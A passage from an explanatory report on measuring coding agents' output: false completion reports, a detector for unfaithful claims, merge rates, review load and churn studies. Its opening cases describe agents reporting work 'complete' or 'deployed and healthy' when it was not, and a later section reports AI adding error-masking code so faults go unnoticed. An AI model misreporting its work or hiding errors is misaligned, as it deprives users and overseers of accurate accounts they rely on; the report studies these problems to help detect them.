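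In case r7156, the agent had to ensure that database tables got the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether they were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before adding the indexes. The tests didn't cover such a table with missing indexes.

In case r4587, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older version, and the new version had not started.

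The table shows what the passive measures would probably record, based on the case descriptions and the measures' definitions. Yang and colleagues didn't collect these figures. The table assumes that the user approved the agent's edits, that the two-week clock starts at the agent's first push, and that nobody changed the code for unrelated reasons.

| Case | Acceptance | Retention at two weeks | Two-week churn |
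|---|---|---|---|
| r6748: changes sent to the wrong place | Edits accepted | 100%, because the repair moved the same commit | 0% |
| r7156: some tables lack indexes | Edits accepted | 100% if nobody finds the gap; at or just below 100% after a repair | 0% if nobody finds the gap; a few lines at most after a repair |
| r4587: old version still running | Edits accepted | 100%, because starting the new version changes no code | 0% |

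The user in r6748 needed a change to reach a pull request, and the user in r4587 needed a fix to be running. Both problems were outside the code, and line counts don't measure either outcome, so the figures would be the same if the agents' reports had been true.

The code itself was faulty in r7156, so a repair could leave a trace. But the repair might mainly add new lines for the missing indexes and keep nearly all of the original code.

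A merge count would do better in r6748, because the pull request would stay open. In r4587, comparing the running version with the latest commit would expose the mistake immediately. Companies can automate both checks.

Yang and colleagues could study these cases only because someone challenged the reports, so the three cases can't show how often this happens.

### Estimating the rate by audit

A company can estimate how often agents' work reports are false by having reviewers compare a random sample of them with the agents' commands and finished work. If 40 of 400 reports contain a false completion claim, the estimated rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The reviewers can also record how serious each false claim is, so that small errors don't dominate the result.

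To do this, the company needs to keep the command logs and the text of the reports. It should also sample from all reports, including those where the developer later discarded the code. If it checks only merged work, it will miss the false reports that developers caught before merging.

An AI detector could check many more reports than people can by hand. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims in a report, compares each with the earlier records, and gives its evidence. Its input doesn't include the user's later reaction. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

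| Researchers' label | Detector raised an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claim | 421 | 63 | 484 |
| Faithful claim | 42 | 1,830 | 1,872 |

The detector caught 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims, a recall of 87.0%. Of its 463 alarms, 421 were correct, a precision of 90.9%. Given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims, the same model had a recall of 59.7% and a precision of 78.8%.

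These results depend on the researchers' labels, which may share some of the detector's mistakes. Some disagreements between the researchers and the detector are also debatable. In one, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The researchers accepted this because the command normally creates that file, but the detector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed.

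A detector's raw alarm rate is a biased estimate, because it misses some false claims and wrongly flags some true ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how the two errors combine:

- alarm rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is the share of faithful claims that the detector correctly leaves alone, which was 97.8% for FaithDetector. Solving for the true rate gives a correction from 1978 that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges:

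- true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If FaithDetector flagged 12% of a company's claims and was as accurate there as in the study, the corrected rate would be (0.12 + 0.978 − 1) ÷ (0.870 + 0.978 − 1), or about 11.6%, which is close to the uncorrected 12%.

It matters much more when false claims are rare, because even a small error rate then produces many false alarms. With an alarm rate of 3%, the corrected rate is only about 0.9%, and roughly three-quarters of the alarms are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how much content breaks a platform's rules.

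A weak detector causes the opposite mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with transaction agents. Even if such a judge reports no problems, the true rate could be high, and no formula can recover it without human checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the sum of recall and specificity is only slightly above 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

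The company therefore can't assume FaithDetector's published accuracy figures apply to its own data, because Yang and colleagues tested the detector only on public repositories, and the company's agents, projects and logs may differ from those in the test. The company should check a random sample of its own agents' claims by hand, including claims the detector didn't flag, to measure the detector's recall and specificity. It also has to use the same unit throughout. FaithDetector's published error rates are per claim, so the company can't use them to correct the share of reports that contain at least one false claim.

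An audit can also test whether retention is related to the truth of agents' reports. The company would divide the audited reports into true and false, then compare how much of the associated code was still unchanged after two weeks. If retention were the same in both groups, it would be useless for detecting false reports in that company. If it were lower after false reports, the gap would help show how often developers discover the problem and change the code.

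Researchers could already try a version of this with SWE-chat, which includes the agents' reports and, for nearly half of its sessions, clear figures on which lines the developer committed. Yang and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

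## Merged pull requests, code review and firms' finished work

Coding agents often deliver their work as a pull request, and a merged pull request is the nearest thing they have to an accepted suggestion. The usual measure is

- merge rate = pull requests merged ÷ pull requests opened

Merging a pull request can be a stricter test than accepting a suggestion with a keypress, because a project can first run its tests and ask a second person to read the change. But many projects merge changes without a recorded review.

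### Merge rates by agent and task

Most of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built the first version for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* by searching for traces that five agents leave, such as Devin's account name or a line crediting Claude as co-author. In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe a later version with 932,791 pull requests. Many researchers use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. The data end on August 1, 2025, so they cover agents that are now well out of date.

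*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) calculated merge rates for nearly the whole subset. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) kept only 7,156 closed pull requests that had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator.

| Author | 2025 study, 500+ stars: share of all opened | 2025 study: share of those closed (calculated) | Rahman and colleagues: share of all opened, averaged over task types | Pinna and colleagues: share of those closed and discussed |
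|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8% | 83% | – | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 75% | 83% | 77.9% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 62% | 66% | 71.9% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70% | 67% | 74.5% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50% | 55% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 54% | 45% | 68.0% |

Copilot has the lowest merge rate across all pull requests, but it ranks above Devin when only closed ones count. In the 2025 study, about 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open when data collection stopped, compared with 3% of Devin's. These open pull requests lower the overall merge rate, even if projects merge them later.

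The agents' ranking also varies between samples. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to be merged than those of Copilot, Cursor and Devin, but its lead over Codex was not significant.

The kind of work matters a great deal too. These are Rahman's merge rates for three common tasks:

| Task | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | Devin | Copilot |
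|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 92% | 75% | 74% | 71% | 61% |
| New features | 81% | 57% | 60% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 82% | 57% | 68% | 43% | 42% |

Pinna and colleagues found a similar gap, with merge rates of 82.1% for documentation and 66.1% for features. At those rates, an agent whose work was 80% documentation and 20% features would have an overall merge rate of 79%, and one with the opposite mix would have a rate of 69%, even if the two agents were equally good at each kind of work. Documentation may be easier for agents, but reviewers may also be less strict about it because poor wording can't crash a program.

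*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which pull requests written with Claude Code were merged less often than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. This suggests that who uses agents doesn't fully explain their lower merge rates.

What happens to an agent's pull request also depends heavily on the repository receiving it. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, after allowing for the agent and the type and size of the change. Rejection rates also varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for human ones. A ranking of agents therefore partly reflects which projects happened to use them.

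### Pull requests merged within a minute

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,707 agent pull requests from AIDev and found that 28.3% merged in under a minute. Almost all of these came from Codex, about 9,350 of roughly 9,540. Merges this fast made up 42.9% of Codex's 21,799 pull requests, 2.9% of Claude's, 1.0% of Devin's and 0.1% of Copilot's.

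Dao and colleagues interpret the instant merges as a sign that agents excel at narrow, well-defined jobs. The changes were indeed smaller, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104 for the rest, and they touched critical configuration files less often. But hardly anyone can check 68 changed lines for correctness in under a minute, so any checking must have happened before the pull request was opened or after the merge.

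When a pull request is merged instantly, someone may well have reviewed the code before opening the request. Russo explains that Codex opens pull requests from the account of the developer who launched it, and that this developer can sometimes merge them too. A developer who has already read the code and run the program may open a pull request only as a formality, but so can one who has read only the agent's report, and the repository's history looks the same in both cases. An instant merge, like an accepted suggestion, may therefore reflect only one person's judgment.

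Copilot opens a pull request before it has finished the code, so there is usually nothing to merge in the first minute. Li and colleagues found that half of Copilot's jobs took more than 12.8 minutes from the creation of the pull request to the end of the agent's work. Copilot's figure of 0.1% therefore doesn't show that its users were more careful.

Instant merges account for much of Codex's lead. If 83 of every 100 Codex pull requests merge and 43 merge within a minute, then 40 of the other 57, or 70%, merge later. Codex's lead over Copilot falls from 38 percentage points in Rahman's data to 10 in Pinna's, where every pull request had some discussion. Pinna's sample also leaves out open pull requests, which helps Copilot.

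Unreviewed merging was common before agents, too. In the 2025 study, 75.3% of human pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 58.2% of agents' pull requests. Automated reviewers were involved in 20.1% of the agents' pull requests and 10.0% of the human ones, which explains part of the difference. But very fast merging seems more typical of agents' work. Russo found that, within the same repositories, agents' pull requests merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as human ones.

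### Reviewers became more permissive without agents too

Companies can use a rising merge rate as evidence that their agents are improving only if reviewers' standards stay the same.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they started working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as one would expect if they were growing complacent about the agents' work. But the reviews of 228 developers in repositories without agent activity changed in the same ways, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development.

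The method is called difference-in-differences:

- estimated effect of agents = change in repositories with agents − change in repositories without them

Suppose the merge rate in a company's repositories rises from 60% to 72% in the year after it adopts agents. If the rate in similar repositories without agents rises from 75% to 85% over the same year, only 2 of the 12 percentage points can be attributed to the agents. Someone using a dashboard that shows only the company's own repositories would attribute all 12 to them.

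The control group doesn't rule out AI in general as a cause of more lenient review. Its developers may have used completion tools or chatbots, which often leave no trace in a repository and could have changed how they review code. This hardly matters for interpreting a merge rate, since more lenient review raises the rate whatever the cause.

Pinna and colleagues found that Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks. More lenient reviewing could have contributed, but some of the rise probably came from better work, because the other agents' rates stayed roughly level and Devin was taking on a growing share of new features, which are harder to get merged. The comparison with other agents is imperfect because the dataset covers most of them for only 11 to 13 weeks.

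The only large effect of agents that Awan found was on pull request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer. Testing also improved slightly. Better descriptions can help a reviewer, but a description serves much the same purpose as a work report, and its length doesn't show whether it is true.

### Code written and work finished in 718 firms

Companies want finished software, but merge rates in public repositories can't show how much they produce. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied this using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells analytics software for engineering teams, and include coding activity on GitHub and tickets in Jira, a program companies use to assign and track work.

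Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use staggered difference-in-differences. They measure how each firm's output changes after it adopts the tool, then subtract the change over the same months in firms that haven't adopted it yet or never do. For example, if one firm adopts agents in March and another in October, the second can serve as a comparison for the first from March to September.

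This measures the effect of adoption only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which should have little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, though a firm expecting a busy year might complete these steps faster.

| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
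|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not statistically significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not statistically significant | +23% |
| Jira tickets resolved | Small increase, not statistically significant | Small increase, not statistically significant |

A ticket counts as resolved once the code for it is in use. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, so at least half of the growth in code didn't lead to more output. Bigger tickets could hide some of the gain, but Chen and Stratton predicted how long each ticket should take an engineer and found no change in the average.

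Resolved tickets also have weaknesses. For example, someone can close a ticket because they believe a false report, or fix a small problem without opening a ticket. Resolved tickets are still closer than lines of code to what a company is paying for.

Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research with a similar result. Developers with AI tools wrote much more code than those without, but new software releases increased less because people still had to do the later stages of the work.

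### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, attracted more comments and more often led to requests for revisions. Their model explains the missing output as a bottleneck. AI raises the number of drafts but can also change their quality, and if each draft needs more attention, the same reviewers get through fewer of them. In its simplest form,

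- changes finished per week = the smaller of (drafts written) and (review hours available ÷ review hours per draft)

Suppose a team writes 100 drafts a week, each takes an hour to review, and the reviewers have 110 hours, so they can review every draft. Agents then raise the number of drafts to 123, and extra revisions raise the review time to 1.05 hours each. The reviewers can now finish about 105 drafts (110 ÷ 1.05), which is 5% more than before, and the other 18 wait in a queue. Only the 23% increase in drafts comes from the study, but the example shows how a modest loss of quality can cancel much of the gain.

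This part of the research is fairly new. Jellyfish summarized a preliminary version covering 500 companies. It reported that code quality didn't seem to be suffering, and listed code review as one of several possible reasons companies weren't shipping more features.

### Whether review is catching poor drafts

One hopeful interpretation is that agents produce weaker drafts but reviewers send them back, so the merged code could be as good as it ever was. A merge would then be much better evidence of quality than an accepted suggestion. METR's study of maintainers showed that a careful reader can also object to things that a test suite misses.

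The reasons for rejection partly support this. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research in which functional failures were the most common problem among rejected agent pull requests that had review comments. But it also cites a hand-checked sample in which most rejections came from failing builds or tests, duplicates, and reviewers abandoning the pull request. A duplicate may contain good code, and an abandoned pull request may never have been read, so a low merge rate isn't clear evidence of bad code either.

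Reviews could also be taking longer because there is more to read. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports a median pull request of 72 lines in June 2026, up from 44 in July 2025, across more than 400 companies. The increase is 64%, rather less than the near doubling in the title. Developers at these companies estimated that AI wrote 51.9% of their code in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 27.4% in DX's first-quarter analysis. DX, which sells tools for measuring AI-written code, treats these answers as estimates of how much work people delegate, not as a count of lines.

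DX blames the growth on wordy AI code, but it didn't compare AI-written pull requests with human ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, found that agent-assisted commits were larger than human-only commits. Chen and Stratton's estimates point to a much smaller effect than DX's trend, since 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests is only about 6% more lines in each. Agents may therefore explain only part of the growth DX recorded.

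At one company, human review seems to have become lighter under the extra load of pull requests. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double the number of pull requests they merged. The engineers had roughly done so by April 2026. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting.

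He and colleagues found no rise in reverted changes or later fixes, so the lighter review shows no sign of having done obvious damage. Automated reviewers may have caught problems before a person looked, leaving little to comment on. But reverts and fixes depend on someone noticing a fault, and a company that sets a target for merges gives authors and reviewers a reason to approve. Bots wrote about half of all comments at this firm, so a count that includes them would greatly overstate how much people commented.

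The hopeful interpretation may be right for some of Chen and Stratton's firms but not for a firm like this one. A company can find out which it resembles by calculating its merge rate separately for pull requests that someone other than the requester reviewed, and by recording how many rounds of revision each one needed. If two agents both get 80% of their pull requests merged, the one that needs one round of revision is much better than the one that needs four.

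## Churn counts across large collections of repositories

If reviewers let weak code through, somebody may have to rewrite it soon after the merge, and churn is the usual measure of that rewriting. GitClear has measured churn across hundreds of repositories since 2020, and other companies quote its figures as proof that AI tools have doubled it. To judge that claim, we need to know what GitClear counted and whether rewriting is a sign of bad code.

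### Why churn became a warning sign

Researchers linked heavy code change to faults long before AI tools existed. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) compared Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a large bundle of updates. The system had about 45 million lines of code in 2,465 binaries (compiled program files). Nagappan and Ball tried to predict each binary's defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines.

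They used eight measures of change. The most basic was

- relative churn = lines added or changed since the last version ÷ all lines in the new version

The other seven included the share of files that had changed and the number of times each one had changed. The measures were "relative" because they were ratios. If developers change 500 lines in a binary of 1,000 lines and 500 in a binary of 100,000, absolute churn is the same, but relative churn is 50% in the first and 0.5% in the second.

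The absolute measures together accounted for about 5% of the variation in defect density, while the relative measures accounted for 81%. Nagappan and Ball then fitted their model to two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, where predicted and actual defect densities had a correlation of 0.89.

Some of the improvement may arise because relative churn and defect density are both divided by the number of lines, so a small binary can easily score high on both. But the share of files changed doesn't involve a line count, and its correlation with defect density was nearly as strong (0.87, compared with 0.88 for relative churn), so the shared divisor probably isn't the whole explanation.

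Unlike two-week churn, relative churn includes every line added between two releases, even for a new feature that worked the first time. If an agent adds 1,000 lines to a program of 4,000 and nobody touches them again, relative churn is 20% and two-week churn is zero. Nagappan and Ball's result suggests that this program would have more defects than one that had hardly changed. Their study is a reason to worry about how much code agents add, but it doesn't establish that rewriting recent lines predicts defects.

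Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues (2010) came closer to testing that in *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*. They looked for "change bursts", in which developers changed the same component repeatedly within a short time. In Windows Vista, a model based on these bursts found 92% of the defect-prone components, and 91% of the components it flagged were defect-prone.

The same method did much worse on Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, where it found only 51% of the defect-prone components. Nagappan and colleagues attribute this to how the two projects accepted changes. Windows developers could commit a change to the main code only after extensive tests and reviews, so having to change it again suggested a problem. Eclipse developers could commit at any time, and repeated changes were often work in progress. The comparison is imperfect because the Eclipse data linked only about 70% of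 fixed problems to the code, but it suggests that churn is a better indicator of defects in projects that check code carefully before committing it.

### The 2024 report and its projection of 7.1%

For GitClear's 2024 report, Harding and Kloster classified 153 million changed lines written between January 2020 and December 2023. About two-thirds came from private companies and the rest from open-source projects. They count churn only in lines already pushed, so their rates leave out anything an agent writes and replaces before the push.

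The table shows their churn rates beside those in a later set of slides, GitClear's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI*, which used a sample of 116 million changed lines.

| Year | 2024 report | Later slides |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | – |
| 2021 | 3.6% | – |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | – |
| 2024 | 7.1% (projected) | – |
| 2025 | – | 5.1% |

The 7.1% is a projection that Harding and Kloster obtained by asking an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the 2022 and 2023 figures and extend it by a year. Two points aren't enough to determine a quadratic curve, and the result is the same as a straight line would give: 5.53 + (5.53 − 3.97) = 7.09. The model's reply included a warning that using only two points could lead to large errors.

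Larridin, a company that advises businesses on measuring AI-written code, nevertheless presents 7.1% as the actual churn rate for 2025. GitClear's own figure for that year is 5.1%.

The measured rise from 3.3% to 5.5% is better evidence, but GitClear's sample also grew, from 497 repositories in 2020 to 1,294 in 2023, and the added repositories may have been projects that change quickly. If the repositories from 2022 had produced as many lines in 2023 as before, with the same 4.0% churn, the new ones would have needed a churn rate of about 10.7% to bring the overall rate to 5.5%. That seems high, so churn probably rose in the older repositories as well. GitClear could settle this by publishing the rate for repositories present in all four years.

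The denominator also affects the trend because it includes moved lines, which developers cut from one place and paste unchanged into another. Their share of all changes fell from 25.0% to 16.9%. If people rarely rewrite lines they have just moved, this fall alone raises the churn rate. Without moved lines in the denominator, churn rises from 4.4% to 6.7%, an increase of 50% instead of 66%.

Harding and Kloster link the rise in churn to AI by citing a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use. The correlation rests on four yearly figures, and those for Copilot use are rough estimates (zero before 2022, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). Almost anything that grew over those years would correlate well with churn. The number of repositories in GitClear's sample, for example, has a correlation of 0.94 with it. AI may well have raised churn, but these data can't show it because they don't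 separate AI-written lines from human-written ones. Studies that follow individual lines try to make that separation.

### Base years in the later figures

A baseline churn rate of 3.3% can refer to either 2020 or 2022. The 2024 report gives 3.3% for 2020 and 4.0% for 2022, while the slides give 3.3% for 2022. The statement that churn would "double" used a different baseline, the 2021 rate of 3.6%.

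Apart from churn, the two samples look very similar. For 2022, the report classed 41.0% of changes as added lines and 20.5% as moved, and the slides have 40.9% and 20.6%. GitClear may therefore have changed how it counts churn as well as which repositories it includes. The apparent fall in churn from 5.5% in 2023 to 5.1% in 2025 isn't a valid comparison because it joins the two series.

Within each series, churn rose by more than half over three years, but even in 2023, the highest year measured, less than 6% of changed lines churned.

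GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) came between the two and was based on 211 million lines written from 2020 to 2024. It found a further increase in short-term churn, but its results on copying were more striking. As LeadDev reported, blocks of five or more lines that duplicated nearby code became eight times as frequent during 2024. That year, developers also copied more lines than they moved for the first time. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* dates the same lines to 2021–2025, which conflicts with the study's own description.

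### Four times the output and nine times the churn

GitClear's early reports could only compare one year with another. In 2025, the company began collecting usage data directly from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, which let it compare developers who used AI heavily with those who didn't. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) analyzed 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work for one week) from commercial teams between September and December 2025.

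Harding measured output partly in Diff Delta, GitClear's own score for how much lasting, substantial change a developer makes. "Regular users" are heavy users of AI, and "power users" are roughly the top 5%.

| Per developer per week | No AI use | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Delta | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Commits | 4.3 | 22.5 | 61 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 points of Diff Delta (calculated) | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

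Regular users produced about 4 times the output of non-users, and power users produced 10 times or more on some measures. Regular users also had more than 9 times the churn. Both can be true because lasting code and churned code are different lines, so someone who writes much more can have more of each. For example, a non-user might write 225 lines a week and soon rewrite 9, while a regular user writes 951 and rewrites 87. The regular user would have 864 lasting lines to the non-user's 216, or 4 times as many, with nearly 10 times the churn. Churn would be 9% of the regular user's lines, compared with 4% of the non-user's.

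The "9 times" in GitClear's publicity therefore sounds much more alarming than the change in the churn rate. Harding's own comparison, 9.4 times the churn for 4.2 times the output, means that churn relative to output was 2.2 times as high. This ratio was lower among power users than among regular users, although there were too few power users for a firm conclusion.

Most of the difference in output probably comes from who uses AI. Harding suggests that senior engineers adopted the tools early, and that developers use more AI in weeks when they are free of meetings and making good progress. Start-ups also adopted them early, and the median start-up developer writes 89% more lasting code than the median developer at a large company. The non-user weeks average 4.3 commits, about half the 8 that Harding gives for a typical contributor, so some may be weeks of holidays or planning.

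To reduce this problem, Harding compared developers with themselves in the same week a year earlier. For regular users, the fourfold difference shrank to a gain of about 25%. This is still an imperfect estimate of AI's contribution. It may be too low because many of these people may have already used AI in 2024, or too high because the weeks of heavy AI use chosen in 2025 may also have been busy weeks.

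The 25% gain in Harding's abstract can't be weighed against the "9x higher code churn" reported next to it, because the gain compares people with their past selves and the churn figure compares them with other people. If today's heavy users already rewrote a lot of their code in 2024, AI may have added much less churn than the ninefold figure suggests.

GitClear has a commercial interest in these results. It sells software that measures churn and duplication, and it recommends such measurement to managers in its reports. Readers had to provide a business email address to get the full 2025 report, so that GitClear could contact them about its products. GitClear (2025) also listed ways to frame that report's findings, including "The year that copy/paste won."

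Customers need measurement whether AI helps or harms, so this interest doesn't depend on every finding being bad news. Harding acknowledges that GitClear's earlier work was closer to the skeptics' view, and the 2026 study also reports benefits, such as four times as much test code from regular users. Harding and Kloster deserve credit for publishing the raw counts behind their 2024 percentages, which made the checks above possible.

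### Duplication and hidden errors in 2026

GitClear's mid-2026 study, produced with the developer-tool company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more lines | +81% |
| Code that masks errors | +47% |
| New code's use of existing functions | −35% |
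| Moved code | −70% |
| Updates to code untouched for over a year | −74% |

Harding told LeadDev that duplication had increased less than before and that churn had risen "only somewhat", which Harding finds encouraging. That doesn't fit the claim that AI makes every measure worse each year. The 81% increase in duplication since 2023 shouldn't be combined with the eightfold increase that the 2025 report gives for 2024. Both figures concern blocks of five or more lines, but they can't both be correct for the same measure and sample.

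The article calls its baseline "pre-AI", but the data start in 2023, when AI assistants were already in wide use. Some of the change may therefore have happened earlier.

AI-assisted commits make up only a quarter of the total, which limits how much of the decline in moved code they can explain. Even if they contained no moved lines and nothing else had changed, they would have to contain 70% of all changed lines for moved code's share of those lines to fall by 70%. They would then be seven times as large as the other commits on average. Undetected AI use and changes in GitClear's sample could each explain some of the remaining decline.

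*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Sahraoui, 2026) examined 50 long-lived open-source Java and Python projects before AI tools, during the period of possible AI assistance, and after agents began contributing. Quality, as measured by an automated checker, was largely stable. In the agent period, the projects had fewer "code smells" (patterns that suggest poor design) for their size. Code didn't become consistently more similar either.

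Sahraoui looked at snapshots of whole projects, most of whose code may be years old, so a decline in the quality of recent changes could take a long time to show up. Established open-source projects may also be more careful about the code they accept than the average company. Both studies can be right, but Sahraoui's is good evidence that projects can adopt agents without an obvious loss of quality.

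### How hidden errors can lower churn

The increase in error masking matters most for interpreting churn. GitClear counts three kinds of code that can keep a program running when something unexpected happens. A catch block runs when an operation fails. A safe-navigation operator returns an empty value when data is missing. A stubbed method is a placeholder that does little or nothing.

Harding attributes the increase to the time and tokens a model needs to work out which inputs a function may receive, when it can more quickly write code that never produces an error, whatever the input. In Harding's words, AI "strongly prefers to write code that won't be labeled as a defect."

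Suppose an agent writes 200 lines of code to get shipping prices from a delivery company, but the request fails for parcels over 30 kilograms. Without a catch block, the program crashes on the first heavy order. A developer rewrites 12 lines on day 3, so two-week churn is 6%. If the agent instead adds a catch block that sets the price to zero, every order goes through and two-week churn is 0%, but the shop pays to ship heavy parcels until someone notices the loss in the accounts three months later.

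The second version is worse for the shop but has lower churn and higher retention, because the catch block makes people less likely to notice the fault within the two weeks.

Catch blocks can be useful. If this one had recorded the failure and asked a member of staff for a price, the order would have gone through and the developer would still have learned about the problem. GitClear measures the density of such code, so the 47% increase may include some sensible error handling. Harding points out that maintainers will have to work out which handlers somebody added for a good reason.

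It is unknown whether hidden errors explain any of the recent flattening in churn. Churn still rose somewhat while error masking increased, so masking has not reduced it overall. GitClear could test whether hidden errors play a part by comparing similar files with and without new silent error handling. If the files with silent handlers had lower churn in the first two weeks but more bug fixes over the following year, low churn would partly result from hiding faults.

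### When high churn is healthy and low churn isn't

Harding and Kloster called churn "mistake code" in 2024. By 2026, Harding was more cautious, explaining that churn has many causes, including indecision about what the product should do, and is not an "unalloyed signal of bad code". Harding still lists whether churn goes with more defects in GitClear's repositories as a question for future research. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because without evidence of that link, a rise in churn shows only that people are rewriting more code.

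Some of the rewriting may be useful. In the security experiment by Perry and colleagues, most of the secure answers had needed significant edits to the AI's output. In the 2026 study, colleagues spent 3.1 times as long reviewing regular users' code as non-users' code, although regular users' output was four times as large. Harding interprets this to mean that senior developers polish the AI's drafts heavily before review, which produces the churn. That is plausible, but shorter reviews relative to output could also mean that colleagues are checking less carefully.

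Churn also depends on when developers push their code. Suppose two developers get the same draft from an agent and make the same corrections the next morning. One pushes the draft before correcting it, and the other pushes only the corrected version. Only the first developer's corrections count as churn, although the final code is identical. A company could therefore lower its churn by telling agents to push less often.

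Code may have low churn because it works, because nobody runs it, like the unused library functions in *Building to the Test*, or because developers are afraid to touch it. The 74% fall in updates to old code could be a sign of such fear, but it could equally mean that teams are spending more of their time on new features.

The table lists evidence that could help a company decide between these explanations.

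| Churn | Healthy explanation | Unhealthy explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Developers are improving early drafts | Developers are repairing faulty code | The reason for each change in a random sample of rewritten lines |
| Low | The code works and needs no changes | Nobody has run the code, or its errors are hidden | Records of which lines have run, and failures that catch blocks suppressed |
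| Low | The code is clear and stable | Developers are afraid to change it | How long a small, planned change to the same code takes |

A company could learn more from spending a few hours on a sample of its rewritten lines than from comparing its churn with GitClear's 5.1%, which comes from other repositories whose developers have their own habits of pushing code. A churn rate of 10% is little cause for concern if 80 of 100 rewritten lines were planned improvements, but if 80 were bug fixes, the company should find out why its tests and reviewers missed the bugs.

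## How long agent-written lines last after merging

GitClear's churn rates combine agent-written lines with all other lines. Researchers compare the two groups by using survival analysis to track individual lines from the merge onward.

### How survival analysis works

A line's lifetime starts when its pull request merges into the project's main branch and ends when a later commit changes or deletes the line, whether or not that commit fixes a fault.

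Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends. Statisticians call these lines censored, because they are known only to have lasted at least that long. Leaving them out would make all code look too short-lived, but new code would look too durable if they were counted as permanent.

The Kaplan-Meier method avoids both errors by including each line only for as long as someone is observing it:

- retention at time t = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …, with one factor for each time up to t at which lines change

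Here d is the number of lines that change at that time, and n is the number still unchanged and under observation just before it.

Suppose a study starts with 1,000 merged lines, and 100 of them change on day 10 after merging. Another 300 of the 1,000 come from newer pull requests and are censored at day 50, because the study ends then with those lines still unchanged. On day 100, 60 of the remaining 600 change. Retention at day 100 is then (1 − 100 ÷ 1,000) × (1 − 60 ÷ 600), or 81%. Counting the 300 censored lines as unchanged at day 100 would give 84%, and dropping them would give 77%.

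A Kaplan-Meier curve plots this estimate over time, starting at 100% and stepping down whenever lines change. The two-week churn is how far the curve has fallen 14 days after the merge.

To compare two groups with a single number, researchers usually estimate a hazard ratio, which here is the rate at which unchanged agent-written lines are changed, divided by the same rate for human-written lines. If 10 in 10,000 unchanged human-written lines change on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 in 10,000 unchanged agent-written lines do. A ratio below 1 means agent-written lines last longer. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

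The usual way to estimate the ratio is the Cox model, which assumes that it stays the same over time. If it does,

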